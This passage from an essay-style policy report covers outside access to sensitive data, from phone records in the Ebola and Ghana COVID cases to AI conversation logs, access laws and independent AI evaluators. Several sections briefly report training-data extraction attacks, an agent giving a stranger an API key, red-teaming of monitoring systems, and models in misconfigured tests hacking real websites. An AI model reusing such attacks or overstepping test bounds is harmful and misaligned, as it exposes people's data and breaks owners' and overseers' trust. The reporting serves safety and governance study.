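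That favourable account reports that the movements of phone users between cities closely matched those of the population, and that the authorities used the results to manage containment. *Cell Phones ≠ Self*, an anthropological study of Sierra Leone, is much more critical. It found that using call records to track contagious people "did not work", and that such experiments can delay an urgent response.

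These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Phone tower data are precise enough to show that many people travel from one city to another. They can't show who infected whom, because Ebola spreads through direct contact with an ill person's body fluids and a rural tower may cover many kilometres. Several people may also share a phone.

Contact tracing also intrudes on people far more than counting travellers does. As Brugh points out, it requires identities, so anonymising the records would defeat its purpose. The more intrusive use was therefore supported by weaker evidence. McDonald's objection seems right about contact tracing but less persuasive against daily totals that an operator calculates on its own servers.

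Both sides also thought that a public authority had to be involved. The Economist expected that regulators in each country would have to order operators to release the records to selected researchers, who would sign agreements on how to use them. McDonald was asking for something similar, but The Economist saw the lack of an order as an obstacle, while McDonald saw the order as a safeguard.

### Consent and emergency powers

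An operator can't realistically ask several million subscribers for permission in the middle of an epidemic. It could ask when they buy a SIM card, but few people would read the clause and most would have no other way to get a phone. Brugh reports another objection, raised in a discussion of McDonald's paper, that consent doesn't prevent abuse if nobody can enforce its terms. Consent may still help people seek redress afterwards.

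Emergency powers let a government act without everyone's permission. They usually come with checks, but Brugh notes that nobody has settled how large an emergency must be to justify them. Public fear makes these powers easier to use, which gives a government a reason to keep people afraid. Brugh also reports that involving lawyers rarely slows a disaster response and responders tend to welcome the guidance.

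### What the Ghanaian courts decided

Ghana's courts later ruled on a government's use of such powers. On 23 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Akufo-Addo issued an order, Executive Instrument 63, that required mobile operators to give subscribers' personal information to the state for contact tracing. Four days later Kelni GVG, the company that ran the government's data platform, emailed operators to ask for more, including customers' mobile-money details in unhashed form, with no code concealing the originals. Francis Kwarteng Arthur, a lawyer and customer of both Vodafone Ghana and MTN, sued the operators, Kelni GVG, the telecoms regulator and the attorney general.

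*Francis Kwarteng Arthur vrs Ghana Telecom Co. Ltd* (2023), a decision of Ghana's Court of Appeal, quotes the High Court's ruling that the president had made the order lawfully and that collecting personal information necessary for contact tracing was proportionate. The High Court refused to quash the order, partly because the pandemic was still going on. Citi Newsroom's *Stop collecting personal details of mobile phone subscribers* (2021) had reported a much broader ruling, in which the court told the regulator to stop collecting subscribers' personal information and the government to delete what it had.

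The court did find that two of the demands, for mobile-money details and for information about customers' international roaming, violated subscribers' privacy. According to Asaase Radio's *Network subscribers case*, the judge found that the president's order didn't cover unhashed mobile-money data and that contact tracing didn't require the roaming data. The court barred operators from handing over any more of this data. It also instructed the authorities to clear the mobile-money data from their electronic and manual records within 14 days (MyJoyOnline, 2021).

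The High Court awarded Arthur 20,000 cedis each from Kelni GVG and the regulator, and 10,000 from Vodafone Ghana. The regulator appealed, arguing among other things that he had shown no personal loss. In February 2023 the Court of Appeal upheld the damages because the disclosure had violated his right to privacy and the judge was entitled to compensate him. This is a useful precedent for people in large datasets, who can rarely prove that a disclosure caused them a loss. The Court of Appeal did overturn an instruction that the government amend its order within 12 months, because a court can't compel the executive to make law.

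The case shows that a valid emergency order can still be too broad, so someone has to check each type of data against the order's purpose before operators hand it over. The High Court ruled 16 months after the email, when operators had already handed over mobile-money details. Although the government had requested the data, Vodafone Ghana had to pay damages for complying with the unlawful part of the request.

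Arthur's case didn't concern the aggregate figures Vodafone Ghana was producing with FlowKit, so the ruling leaves open how a Ghanaian court would treat a project that never reveals an individual's records.

### The people in conversation logs and training text

When an AI company gives outside researchers access, its users have no say, and neither do the people those users write about or the people who appear in its training text.

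Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help with a letter to a landlord and explains that the rent is late because their sister has just started cancer treatment. The user accepted the company's terms, which may allow some outside review, but the sister never did and probably doesn't know the conversation exists. An assessor who reads it learns about her health, her family's finances and perhaps her address.

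A conversation with a model would reveal much more about a person than a call record, which contains no message. It can also identify people after software has removed their names. A rare illness, an occupation and a small town may together identify someone, much as four places and times do in phone data.

Many safety tests avoid this problem because evaluators write the prompts themselves. It arises when researchers study how a model behaves with real customers, or search company logs for a failure that tests missed. Contracts tend to protect people at publication. For example, Anthropic has the right to remove customer data from METR's published work, but this doesn't stop an assessor from seeing the data first.

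Training text raises a similar difficulty, because a model can memorise parts of it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses by querying GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce training text, including personal contact details, by asking it to repeat one word forever. People can therefore learn private information from a model without opening its training files. Both tests used old models, so they are weak evidence of how often models in late 2026 reveal such information.

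Goyal and colleagues list the extraction of training data as a risk of giving someone even an ordinary online interface. The risk may be greater with evaluators, who often use a version of the model without refusal training, which may be more likely to reveal someone's details. A developer could reduce the risk by filtering personal information out of the training text, but a filter will miss some.

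### Studying conversations without reading them

Companies can learn a lot from conversations without having anyone read them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked at emotional reliance on the chatbot. Its analysis of real conversations worked like this:

1. OpenAI counted the daily messages of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, and used only those counts to pick out the heaviest users.
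2. Automated classifiers labelled the heavy users' conversations and those of a random comparison group. No person reviewed them.
3. A pop-up survey asked users about their experience. The researchers analysed the comparison group's answers only in aggregate, but matched heavy users' answers to their use of ChatGPT.
4. The researchers did not use the account identifier to connect any of this to other information about the person.

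The system still handled individual records in the third step, so the protection came from keeping people from reading the text and limiting which records OpenAI joined. Another OpenAI study that year, *How People Use ChatGPT*, added a data clean room, a secured system where an analyst can combine two datasets but take out only approved summaries. The study also set a minimum size for the groups in its results, similar to the small-count rules for phone data.

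This is essentially the question-and-answer model that de Montjoye and colleagues described for phone records, with the same advantages. It suits questions about how common something is, such as what share of users turn to a chatbot when they are lonely. Outsiders could also choose the questions, if the company agreed to run their classifiers.

Giving researchers only a classifier's total count works badly for rare failures. Suppose a model deceives its user in 100 of a million conversations, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 10,089 conversations, fewer than 1% of which are real cases. A researcher who saw only the total would overestimate the problem about a hundredfold. Correcting the estimate requires knowing the classifier's error rates, and someone has to read a sample of conversations to measure them.

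Volunteers could supply that sample, although they may not talk to a chatbot the way other people do. For the flagged conversations, a reasonable compromise would be to strip out names automatically and let a few assessors read them on the company's machines. The company would record which conversations each assessor opened. Reading 10,000 conversations is still intrusive, but much less so than giving an assessor free access to a million.

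Summaries can also leak private information. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise clusters of similar conversations. A summary can repeat a detail that appeared in only one conversation. *CanaryBench* (2026) measures such leaks.

### Laws that give outsiders access

As of December 2026, no law seems to give independent researchers a general right to examine a frontier model. The European Commission has the strongest power to examine one. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, which seems broad enough to cover a model's internals. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever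 is higher, on a company that refuses.

Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so an outside researcher could get access this way. But the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model and whom to appoint, so a university can't invoke the article to study a question of its own.

Europe's Digital Services Act gives researchers their own right to request data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 40, researchers who want to study systemic risks in the EU apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. Researchers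 have been able to request non-public data under this procedure since October 2025.

The data-access rule in the EU's Digital Services Act is probably the closest thing in law to a compulsory data collaborative, but its drafters had services such as social networks and online marketplaces in mind. It might one day help researchers study chatbot conversations, if the European Commission designates the chatbot service as a very large platform or search engine, but it offers no clear route to a model's weights or training records.

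American state laws mostly focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but according to Goyal and colleagues, it defines the term so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify. Illinois has gone further with a law that, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

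The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would create a much stronger federal right. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess how well the developer controls catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The developer would have to give the verifier timely access to the unredacted materials, records, staff and systems reasonably required for the assessment. Breaking this rule could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day.

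The developer could set only narrow security and confidentiality terms. The verifier would report at least every six months and would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no right of access for academics. Under the bill, a verifier could subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, who would take on the same confidentiality duties. A university laboratory might gain access that way, but it would be working on the verifier's questions. The bill would also block states from imposing their own audit rules for catastrophic risk, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

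The bill has a gap in its protection of users' privacy. It allows personal information to be removed from the public version of a report, but the clause on terms that a developer may impose on a verifier covers trade secrets and confidential business information and doesn't mention users. A developer that wanted to remove names from conversation logs before handing them over might have to argue that the verifier didn't reasonably need the names. Adding personal data to the clause would be an easy fix.

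The bill may never become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if the FRONTIER Act did pass, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire a verifier would start no earlier than a year after the first suitable licence. If the department used all its time, the duty would start about 18 months after the bill became law at the earliest.

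### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access has the advantage of already existing. METR is working inside Anthropic without any law requiring it. Staff who have been encouraged to talk openly will probably reveal more than staff who answer a legal demand with a lawyer present. A company can also open up new kinds of material as soon as someone thinks of a use for them, whereas a statute covers only what it defines. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it would not help a researcher studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

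The argument for compelling companies to give access is that they can otherwise refuse, or agree to very little. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill, says the best independent evaluators "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the only outside inquiry consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. Voluntary arrangements can also fail without anyone refusing outright, as in the Ebola talks, because nobody has a duty to decide.

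A legal right is of little use without people to exercise it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different American proposal, which would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so how well the requirement worked would depend on CAISI's staffing. The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem, because it relies on verifiers that do not yet have a licence.

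Legally compelling companies to share data doesn't protect the people in the records either. In Ghana, the state asked for too much data and operators complied. A law that opens AI companies to inspection should therefore specify which personal data an inspector may see and for what purpose, and require an independent reviewer to check each request before any data is shared. The Digital Services Act comes closest, because a regulator reviews each application first. The same procedure would make sense for conversation logs, where a few weeks' delay usually does little harm, but it would only slow evaluators down in tests that involve no personal data.

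## Choosing an intermediary

Few research groups can negotiate with a phone operator or an AI company on their own, so many depend on an intermediary, an organisation that handles the data or model for others and vouches for both sides. The GSMA tried to do this during the Ebola epidemic and failed. Flowminder has had more success. AI companies are now choosing among several kinds of organisation for similar work.

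### What an intermediary does

Suppose 20 research groups each want to study models from five companies. An intermediary reduces the number of contracts they need from 100 (20 × 5) to 25, because each group and each company signs only once, with the intermediary. Each company also has to vet one organisation's security instead of 20.

The intermediary also supplies technical skill. A demographer who wants to know how many people left a city shouldn't have to learn how a mobile operator stores billions of call records, and the operator's engineers don't have time to teach every demographer.

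The intermediary also carries the confidentiality duties. If a secret leaks, the company knows whom to hold responsible, and the intermediary could lose its other partnerships, so it has a stronger reason to be careful than a team that needs the data for one paper. But it also has a reason not to upset the company, which matters a great deal when it is judging whether the company's models are safe, though little when it is counting displaced people.

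### Flowminder's role

Flowminder grew out of the work in Haiti. Linus Bengtsson, who led the study of displacement after the 2010 earthquake, was one of its founders. Smallwood, Lefebvre and Bengtsson describe it as a non-profit foundation based in Sweden, the UK and Switzerland.

Within nine days of the April 2015 Nepal earthquake, Flowminder and its partners had a system in place to estimate displacement, according to the study of rapid assessments mentioned earlier. The first analyses for Haiti had taken four months. Experience probably explains much of the difference, since Flowminder already had a method that had worked in Haiti and could point to that work when it asked an operator for data.

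Flowminder's legal position also makes it easier for an operator to agree. Under European data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Flowminder explains that the operator remains the controller and Flowminder acts as processor, whichever arrangement they choose. In some arrangements the operator does all preprocessing of personal data itself, and in others approved outsiders get aggregates through FlowKit.

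The role of processor would suit an AI evaluator badly, because a processor must follow the company's instructions and so couldn't decide what to investigate. An evaluator that chose which customer conversations to search, and why, might count as a controller alongside the company, with its own legal duties to the people in those conversations.

Donors, including the GSMA, have paid for much of Flowminder's work. Grants usually run for a fixed period, so they are a weak basis for a service that must be ready for a disaster at any time. But donor funding raises few doubts about the results, since donors and operators have little to gain from a higher or lower count of displaced people. The source of funding matters much more when the intermediary has to judge the company that owns the asset.

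### The candidates for model access

Anthropic and OpenAI have so far mostly chosen specialist evaluators, but also a consultancy (Accenture) and a company that makes tools for interpreting models' internal calculations (Goodfire). Government institutes also test frontier models. The table compares them.

| Candidate | Who pays | What it may see | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Donors; AI companies give free use of their models | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its own board |
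| Transluce, at OpenAI | Not OpenAI, apart from computing, devices and workspace | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and safety documents | Its own board; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Favours fair payment for evaluators | Models during training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | Its own board |
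| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Investors and customers | Material for an agreed set of questions | Its owners |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | The newest models and their safeguards | Its shareholders, and Anthropic as a client |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | What developers provide, sometimes with safety filters off | The British government |

These organisations disagree about payment. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes the same commitment for a six-week project. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in larger, more established industries. This is a reasonable argument, because unpaid evaluators can do only as much work as their donors will fund. Apollo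 Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, which would be a substantial cost for a small organisation to absorb.

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic wrote a month later that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture seems to fail the operational part of that test if its programmers rely on Claude every day.

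Accenture can supply far more people than any of the specialist evaluators, and much of the work of checking a company's safeguards is routine. Anthropic accepted that it would be better to fund evaluators from a common pool or through government, but said that neither source exists yet. Several companies would pay into a pool, and someone else would choose the evaluator and set the fee. Evaluators could then earn a living without having to please the company they are assessing, so a pool seems worth setting up even if it starts small.

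### How METR keeps secrets

METR works with competing companies, so it has to keep each company's secrets from the public, from the other companies and sometimes from its own staff. In February 2026 METR described how it does this.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and puts the level at the start of document and chat channel names so that staff can see how to treat the contents without relying on memory. Software also stops staff from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

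Unreleased models get the strictest treatment:

1. METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab".
2. Only researchers involved in that evaluation can query the model or read its replies.
3. They work in a secret copy of METR's testing code, which other staff can't open.

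METR restricts devices as well as people. Most of its services accept logins only from approved devices, and its computers run only approved programs. Only authorised machines can decrypt certain sensitive files. A central system collects logs, looks for signs of a hijacked account or unusual access to data, and escalates any alert not resolved within 12 hours.

METR's rules about conversation are more unusual. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in a live mock interview. METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something can be a slip, because listeners can work out by elimination what it does have. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews what went wrong, and recognises staff who handle secrets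 carefully.

This system seems worth copying because it covers what people remember as well as what they store. A phone-data project needs it less, since most of what its analysts learn is either a harmless total or a fact about a private individual that no one should be looking for.

The rules also limit what the public hears. METR's staff may criticise a company's published safety policy, but METR asks them not to make sweeping comments outside official communication, such as saying that no company has a model close to a given level of ability. This restriction may be necessary for access, but it stops some of the best-informed people in the field from speaking freely about it.

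### Whether the evaluators are independent

METR's finances are more independent than Accenture's. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026.

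In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) nevertheless answers with a flat no. The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the comparison with bank examiners.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the staff with close ties assess their friends' work.

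The essay also traces METR's money back towards Anthropic. A recent $10 million came from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which was funded by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. This is the weakest of the objections, because $10 million is small next to $71 million and a donor two steps removed has much less influence than a paying client.

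The free tokens tie METR to AI companies more directly. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so accepting them is much like accepting money. METR could probably replace its office space or a single donor, but it would struggle to buy as much model use at list prices. A company could therefore slow METR's research by charging it for tokens, without refusing it access to anything.

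Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company of thousands. Gyges exaggerates in doubting that METR has enough relevant staff for a poker game, since METR's website lists 25 technical staff and six now work at Anthropic. But the basic point holds, because six people can answer a few well-chosen questions but can't watch everything a company does.

The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Even with more staff or funding with fewer conflicts of interest, METR would still depend on Anthropic's permission.

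One can reply that no other body is better placed. METR has published 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developers, and few other organisations have comparable experience. A new auditor would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom know one another. Mowshowitz, who criticises the limits on OpenAI's pilots, still considers all four assessors good choices.

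METR has also published findings that its hosts probably didn't welcome. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This is decent evidence that social ties haven't made METR useless, though it doesn't show what a less friendly evaluator would have found.

The reply justifies giving METR access, but it doesn't make the comparison with bank examiners valid or excuse avoidable conflicts of interest. METR could, for example, keep anyone with a close friend at Anthropic off its Anthropic team.

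A common standard could require such steps. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published one called AEF-1, and Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a well-paid post at the company while writing the report. The standard is also lenient about friends and family, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

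The Forum could close most of these gaps by asking for more disclosure and adding waiting periods. Bak-Coleman's other complaint, that evaluators may soften a report to protect their future access, is much harder to fix. Disclosure doesn't help because everyone already knows that evaluators want to keep their access.

Using several evaluators may help less than it seems to. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that people move from one evaluator to another, and between evaluators and AI companies. One METR board member, for instance, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Two evaluators with the same donors, friends and ideas about risk could easily overlook the same problem. A government institute or a university team would add more variety than another organisation from the same network.

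### When the intermediary fails

An intermediary that reduces 100 contracts to 25 also holds many companies' secrets in one place. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that its confidentiality system didn't prevent, both in the months after it described that system.

In March, one of METR's researchers set up a personal cloud server to run AI agents. A flaw in the software left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with a model developer, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run public models, consuming credits worth about $600,000.

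METR didn't notice sooner partly because its own research uses so many tokens that heavy traffic looked normal. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived and no spending limit stopped the thief. The sum supports Gyges's argument that free tokens are worth real money.

The damage was limited because the researcher had no access to unreleased models or company secrets. Dividing staff into separate groups therefore worked as METR had intended, even though its device rules did not cover the personal server.

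In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently in search of frontier models. During the same period, it accidentally left a database of unpublished results accessible through its public website. The database should have held only results from public models, but someone had mistakenly put some sensitive model outputs in it. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never discovered it.

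The second incident is more worrying, because the barrier around sensitive material had failed before any attack. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and begun monitoring for unusual use of keys. Its work inside Anthropic should be less exposed to this kind of failure, because its team there uses Anthropic's equipment. Flowminder gets the same benefit by keeping call records on an operator's servers.

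An intermediary can also harm people who have nothing to do with the research. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking abilities, had misconfigured its testing environment. OpenAI's models had internet access, although Irregular had told them they didn't. The made-up name of a target in one exercise happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the test.

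The same environment affected several developers. Irregular reported related incidents involving other companies' models, and Meta confirmed that one of its models had got onto the internet because of a misconfiguration by Irregular and hacked another company, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. If each developer had built its own environment, one mistake would probably have affected only one developer. But each of the five developers could then have made its own mistake, and some might have been less careful than a specialist.

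Government institutes make mistakes too. In July the UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access so that they could download tools for a hacking exercise, but didn't tell them which uses were allowed. It later found 19 occasions when models had gone beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute noticed the activity three days after the exercise began and contained it within about an hour.

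Intermediaries are worth using despite these failures, because a university laboratory running its own tests would probably have weaker security than METR and less experience than Irregular. But the failures suggest that a developer should inspect an intermediary's systems before handing over a model, especially one whose safeguards are off. Trying to reach an outside website from the test environment before each exercise would probably have revealed Irregular's error.

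### Who is left out

An intermediary widens access only if other people can use it. Flowminder analyses call records for relief agencies and governments, and some mobile operators let approved outsiders send requests through its software, FlowKit. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce mostly use their access to answer their own questions. Other researchers can learn from their reports, but a professor with a new test for deception can't submit it to them and expect results.

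The online essay *Model access for third-parties* argues that safety researchers outside AI companies should have access to the same models as the companies' own staff. It lists many groups that might need this access, including academic laboratories, interpretability researchers, forecasters and engineers working on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. The evaluators that now have places inside companies are a small part of that list.

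The essay, which is mainly about using models to speed up research, argues that a fixed delay in access hurts outsiders more as progress accelerates. In a forecast it cites, the best internal models at one point make software research 84 times as fast, while models three months older make it only nine times as fast. The essay says these figures probably overstate the gap, because outsiders work on problems where AI helps less. It also says that giving equal access to three to five organisations might capture most of the benefit.

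That concession is less convincing for research on the models themselves. One commenter on the essay argues that this purpose is about as important and requires different permissions, such as fine-tuning and access to a model's internals. A handful of organisations could make good use of a faster research assistant, but they are likely to share assumptions about how a model might fail. An outsider might test for something they hadn't considered.

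Secrecy about who has access makes exclusion harder to challenge, because researchers can't argue for fairer access if they don't know what anyone else has. Some commenters thought evaluators should keep quiet about special access so that other groups wouldn't pester companies for the same treatment. Others replied that companies can easily refuse such requests, and that evaluators need to be free to complain publicly when a restriction hampers their work. The second view seems right, although METR may have to hide a codename or a release date.

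A company could require its intermediary to reserve some of its time and computing power for outside proposals. A panel that doesn't include the company would choose among them, and the intermediary's staff would run the chosen experiments, check the results, and return them. Outsiders would never handle the model, so admitting more of them would add less risk than giving each one an account. The company would have to agree to a wider range of questions, and the intermediary would need more staff.

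The National Deep Inference Fabric might be a better intermediary than an evaluator, because it exists to run other people's experiments. But it would first have to show that it can protect a closed model.

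## Writing the access agreement

Even with a willing company and a trustworthy intermediary, research can't begin until both sides sign a contract. The best evidence on how long that takes comes from the World Bank team that sent its code to mobile operators during the COVID-19 pandemic. The team considered 41 countries, 28 of them in Africa, and later reported where its attempts failed and why.

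### Most attempts took months or failed

After looking at local sensitivities, the team dropped four countries and tried to get data in the rest.

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| The team sought access | 37 |
| Operators agreed within seven months | 16 |
| Governments had also agreed within seven months, and analysis could start | 5 |
| Analysis was possible within a year | 9 |

About a quarter of the attempts succeeded within a year. The team had the World Bank's backing, an urgent purpose and free software to offer, so a university asking for the same data would probably do worse. But the pandemic also kept operators busy with the surge in people working from home. A project with more time and only one country to cover might have better odds.

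Government approval was the main obstacle in almost half of the 37 countries, and an operator's agreement didn't remove it. In seven countries, the operator agreed but the project had not started a year later. Three of those countries had presidential elections in 2020, and their governments considered even aggregated figures on people's movements too sensitive at that time. In another three, the team was still talking to the government, and in the seventh, the data cost too much.

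In almost 20% of the countries, the team and the operator never signed a contract. The agreements were long, and operators that were giving their data away were reluctant to pay lawyers to review them. Price was the main obstacle in only one country, but the team had little funding at short notice, so it made progress mostly where operators were willing to work for free.

Whom the team approached also mattered. One agreement with Vodafone's head office made it possible to get data from four countries, although each still needed local approval and not all of them went ahead. Going directly to a local operator was much faster but covered only one country. Of the nine successes, four came through head offices, two through regulators, two through local operators and one through an intermediary.

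AI developers should be able to move faster, because a voluntary pilot generally doesn't need government permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access on 12 September 2026, and the company signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, about nine weeks later. Those agreements were narrow, which probably helped. The trouble with lawyers is more likely to carry over, since each developer and evaluator may draft their agreement from scratch. Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates, which would have helped the World Bank too.

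### Exclusive deals

Some of the World Bank's attempts failed because another organisation already had an agreement with the operator. In one African country, an intermediary was already analysing an operator's records for the health ministry. The same figures could have served other development agencies, but the contract covered only the two parties that signed it. Other operators were free to take on a new partner but didn't want to go through another long negotiation.

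In one country the parties avoided this by having the operator sign with a single organisation and let it pass the aggregates to others working on the pandemic. A clause like that adds very little work for an operator, because it has already produced the figures.

Exclusivity would do more damage with models than with shared data, because one evaluator may overlook a problem that another would find. OpenAI avoided exclusivity by starting with four assessors. Developers may still be reluctant to add more, since every team needs vetting, company devices, a place to work and engineers' time. A contract should at least state that the company may work with other evaluators. It could also let an evaluator share its test methods once the company has checked them for secrets.

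### Agreements made before a crisis

The World Bank team got its first figures from a country where the legal work was already done. The operator had previously shared data for a model of a cholera outbreak, and it agreed to provide new data under the old agreement. The regulator approved this because of the existing partnership. It took some time to get the team's code working on the operator's system, but the engineers could help fix it because senior managers supported the project.

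Earlier work helped even when it was unrelated to disease. In another country, a government agency was already receiving records from all the operators for a transport project and readily agreed to the new use. In two more, the University of Tokyo had an existing relationship with the regulator. These cases don't prove that early agreements cause later success, because operators and governments that have shared data once are probably more willing to share it in general. But Vodafone Ghana's experience with FlowKit, which it installed the year before the pandemic, also suggests that earlier work helps.

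The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is to settle terms during an emergency. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, because they had to go back to clear up questions and make up for gaps in the information behind their early drafts. Charnock and colleagues argue that a standing arrangement would speed up such work, since the contracts would already exist and the evaluators would know the company's systems.

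A standing agreement has to specify what sets off a new investigation. Charnock and colleagues suggest events such as a serious incident, a large jump in a model's abilities, the failure of a safety control, or a decision to give AI agents more tools or permissions. Outsiders usually can't see these events, so the contract needs to require the company to report them, preferably within a fixed number of days.

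### What OpenAI's pilots cover

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors give a good idea of what a contract for model access has to settle. The company had already set much of the agenda in September, when it published four areas it wanted assessors to work on and seven principles for how they should do so, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

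| Assessor | What it studies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Four months; selected models and records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; selected tests |
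| Goodfire | Models' internal calculations during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's scope seems the best designed, because OpenAI knows what it is exposing and METR doesn't have to say in advance what it hopes to find. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can sample checkpoints, training attempts and the records of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes earlier tests of models' abilities that worked similarly, with outside teams applying their own methods.

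Apollo Research's agreement starts from four claims that it will test:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect it.

Apollo Research had argued for this approach in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators verify or refute developers' safety claims. A clear claim shows what evidence an evaluator needs. To check the third claim, for example, Apollo would need records from wherever OpenAI's staff use its models.

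The claims are broad, but the access OpenAI promised for the first stage covers only "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data. This wording doesn't specify who does the selecting, and by early December OpenAI and Apollo seem to have disagreed about that. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might not be able to reach a conclusion. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

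It isn't clear from that account whether OpenAI withdrew something it had promised or interpreted vague terms in its own favour. Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so it knew it was accepting a compromise. Either way, a more precise contract would have helped. For each claim, it could list the models, dates and kinds of record the evaluator may examine. If the company withheld any of them, the evaluator would mark that claim as untested.

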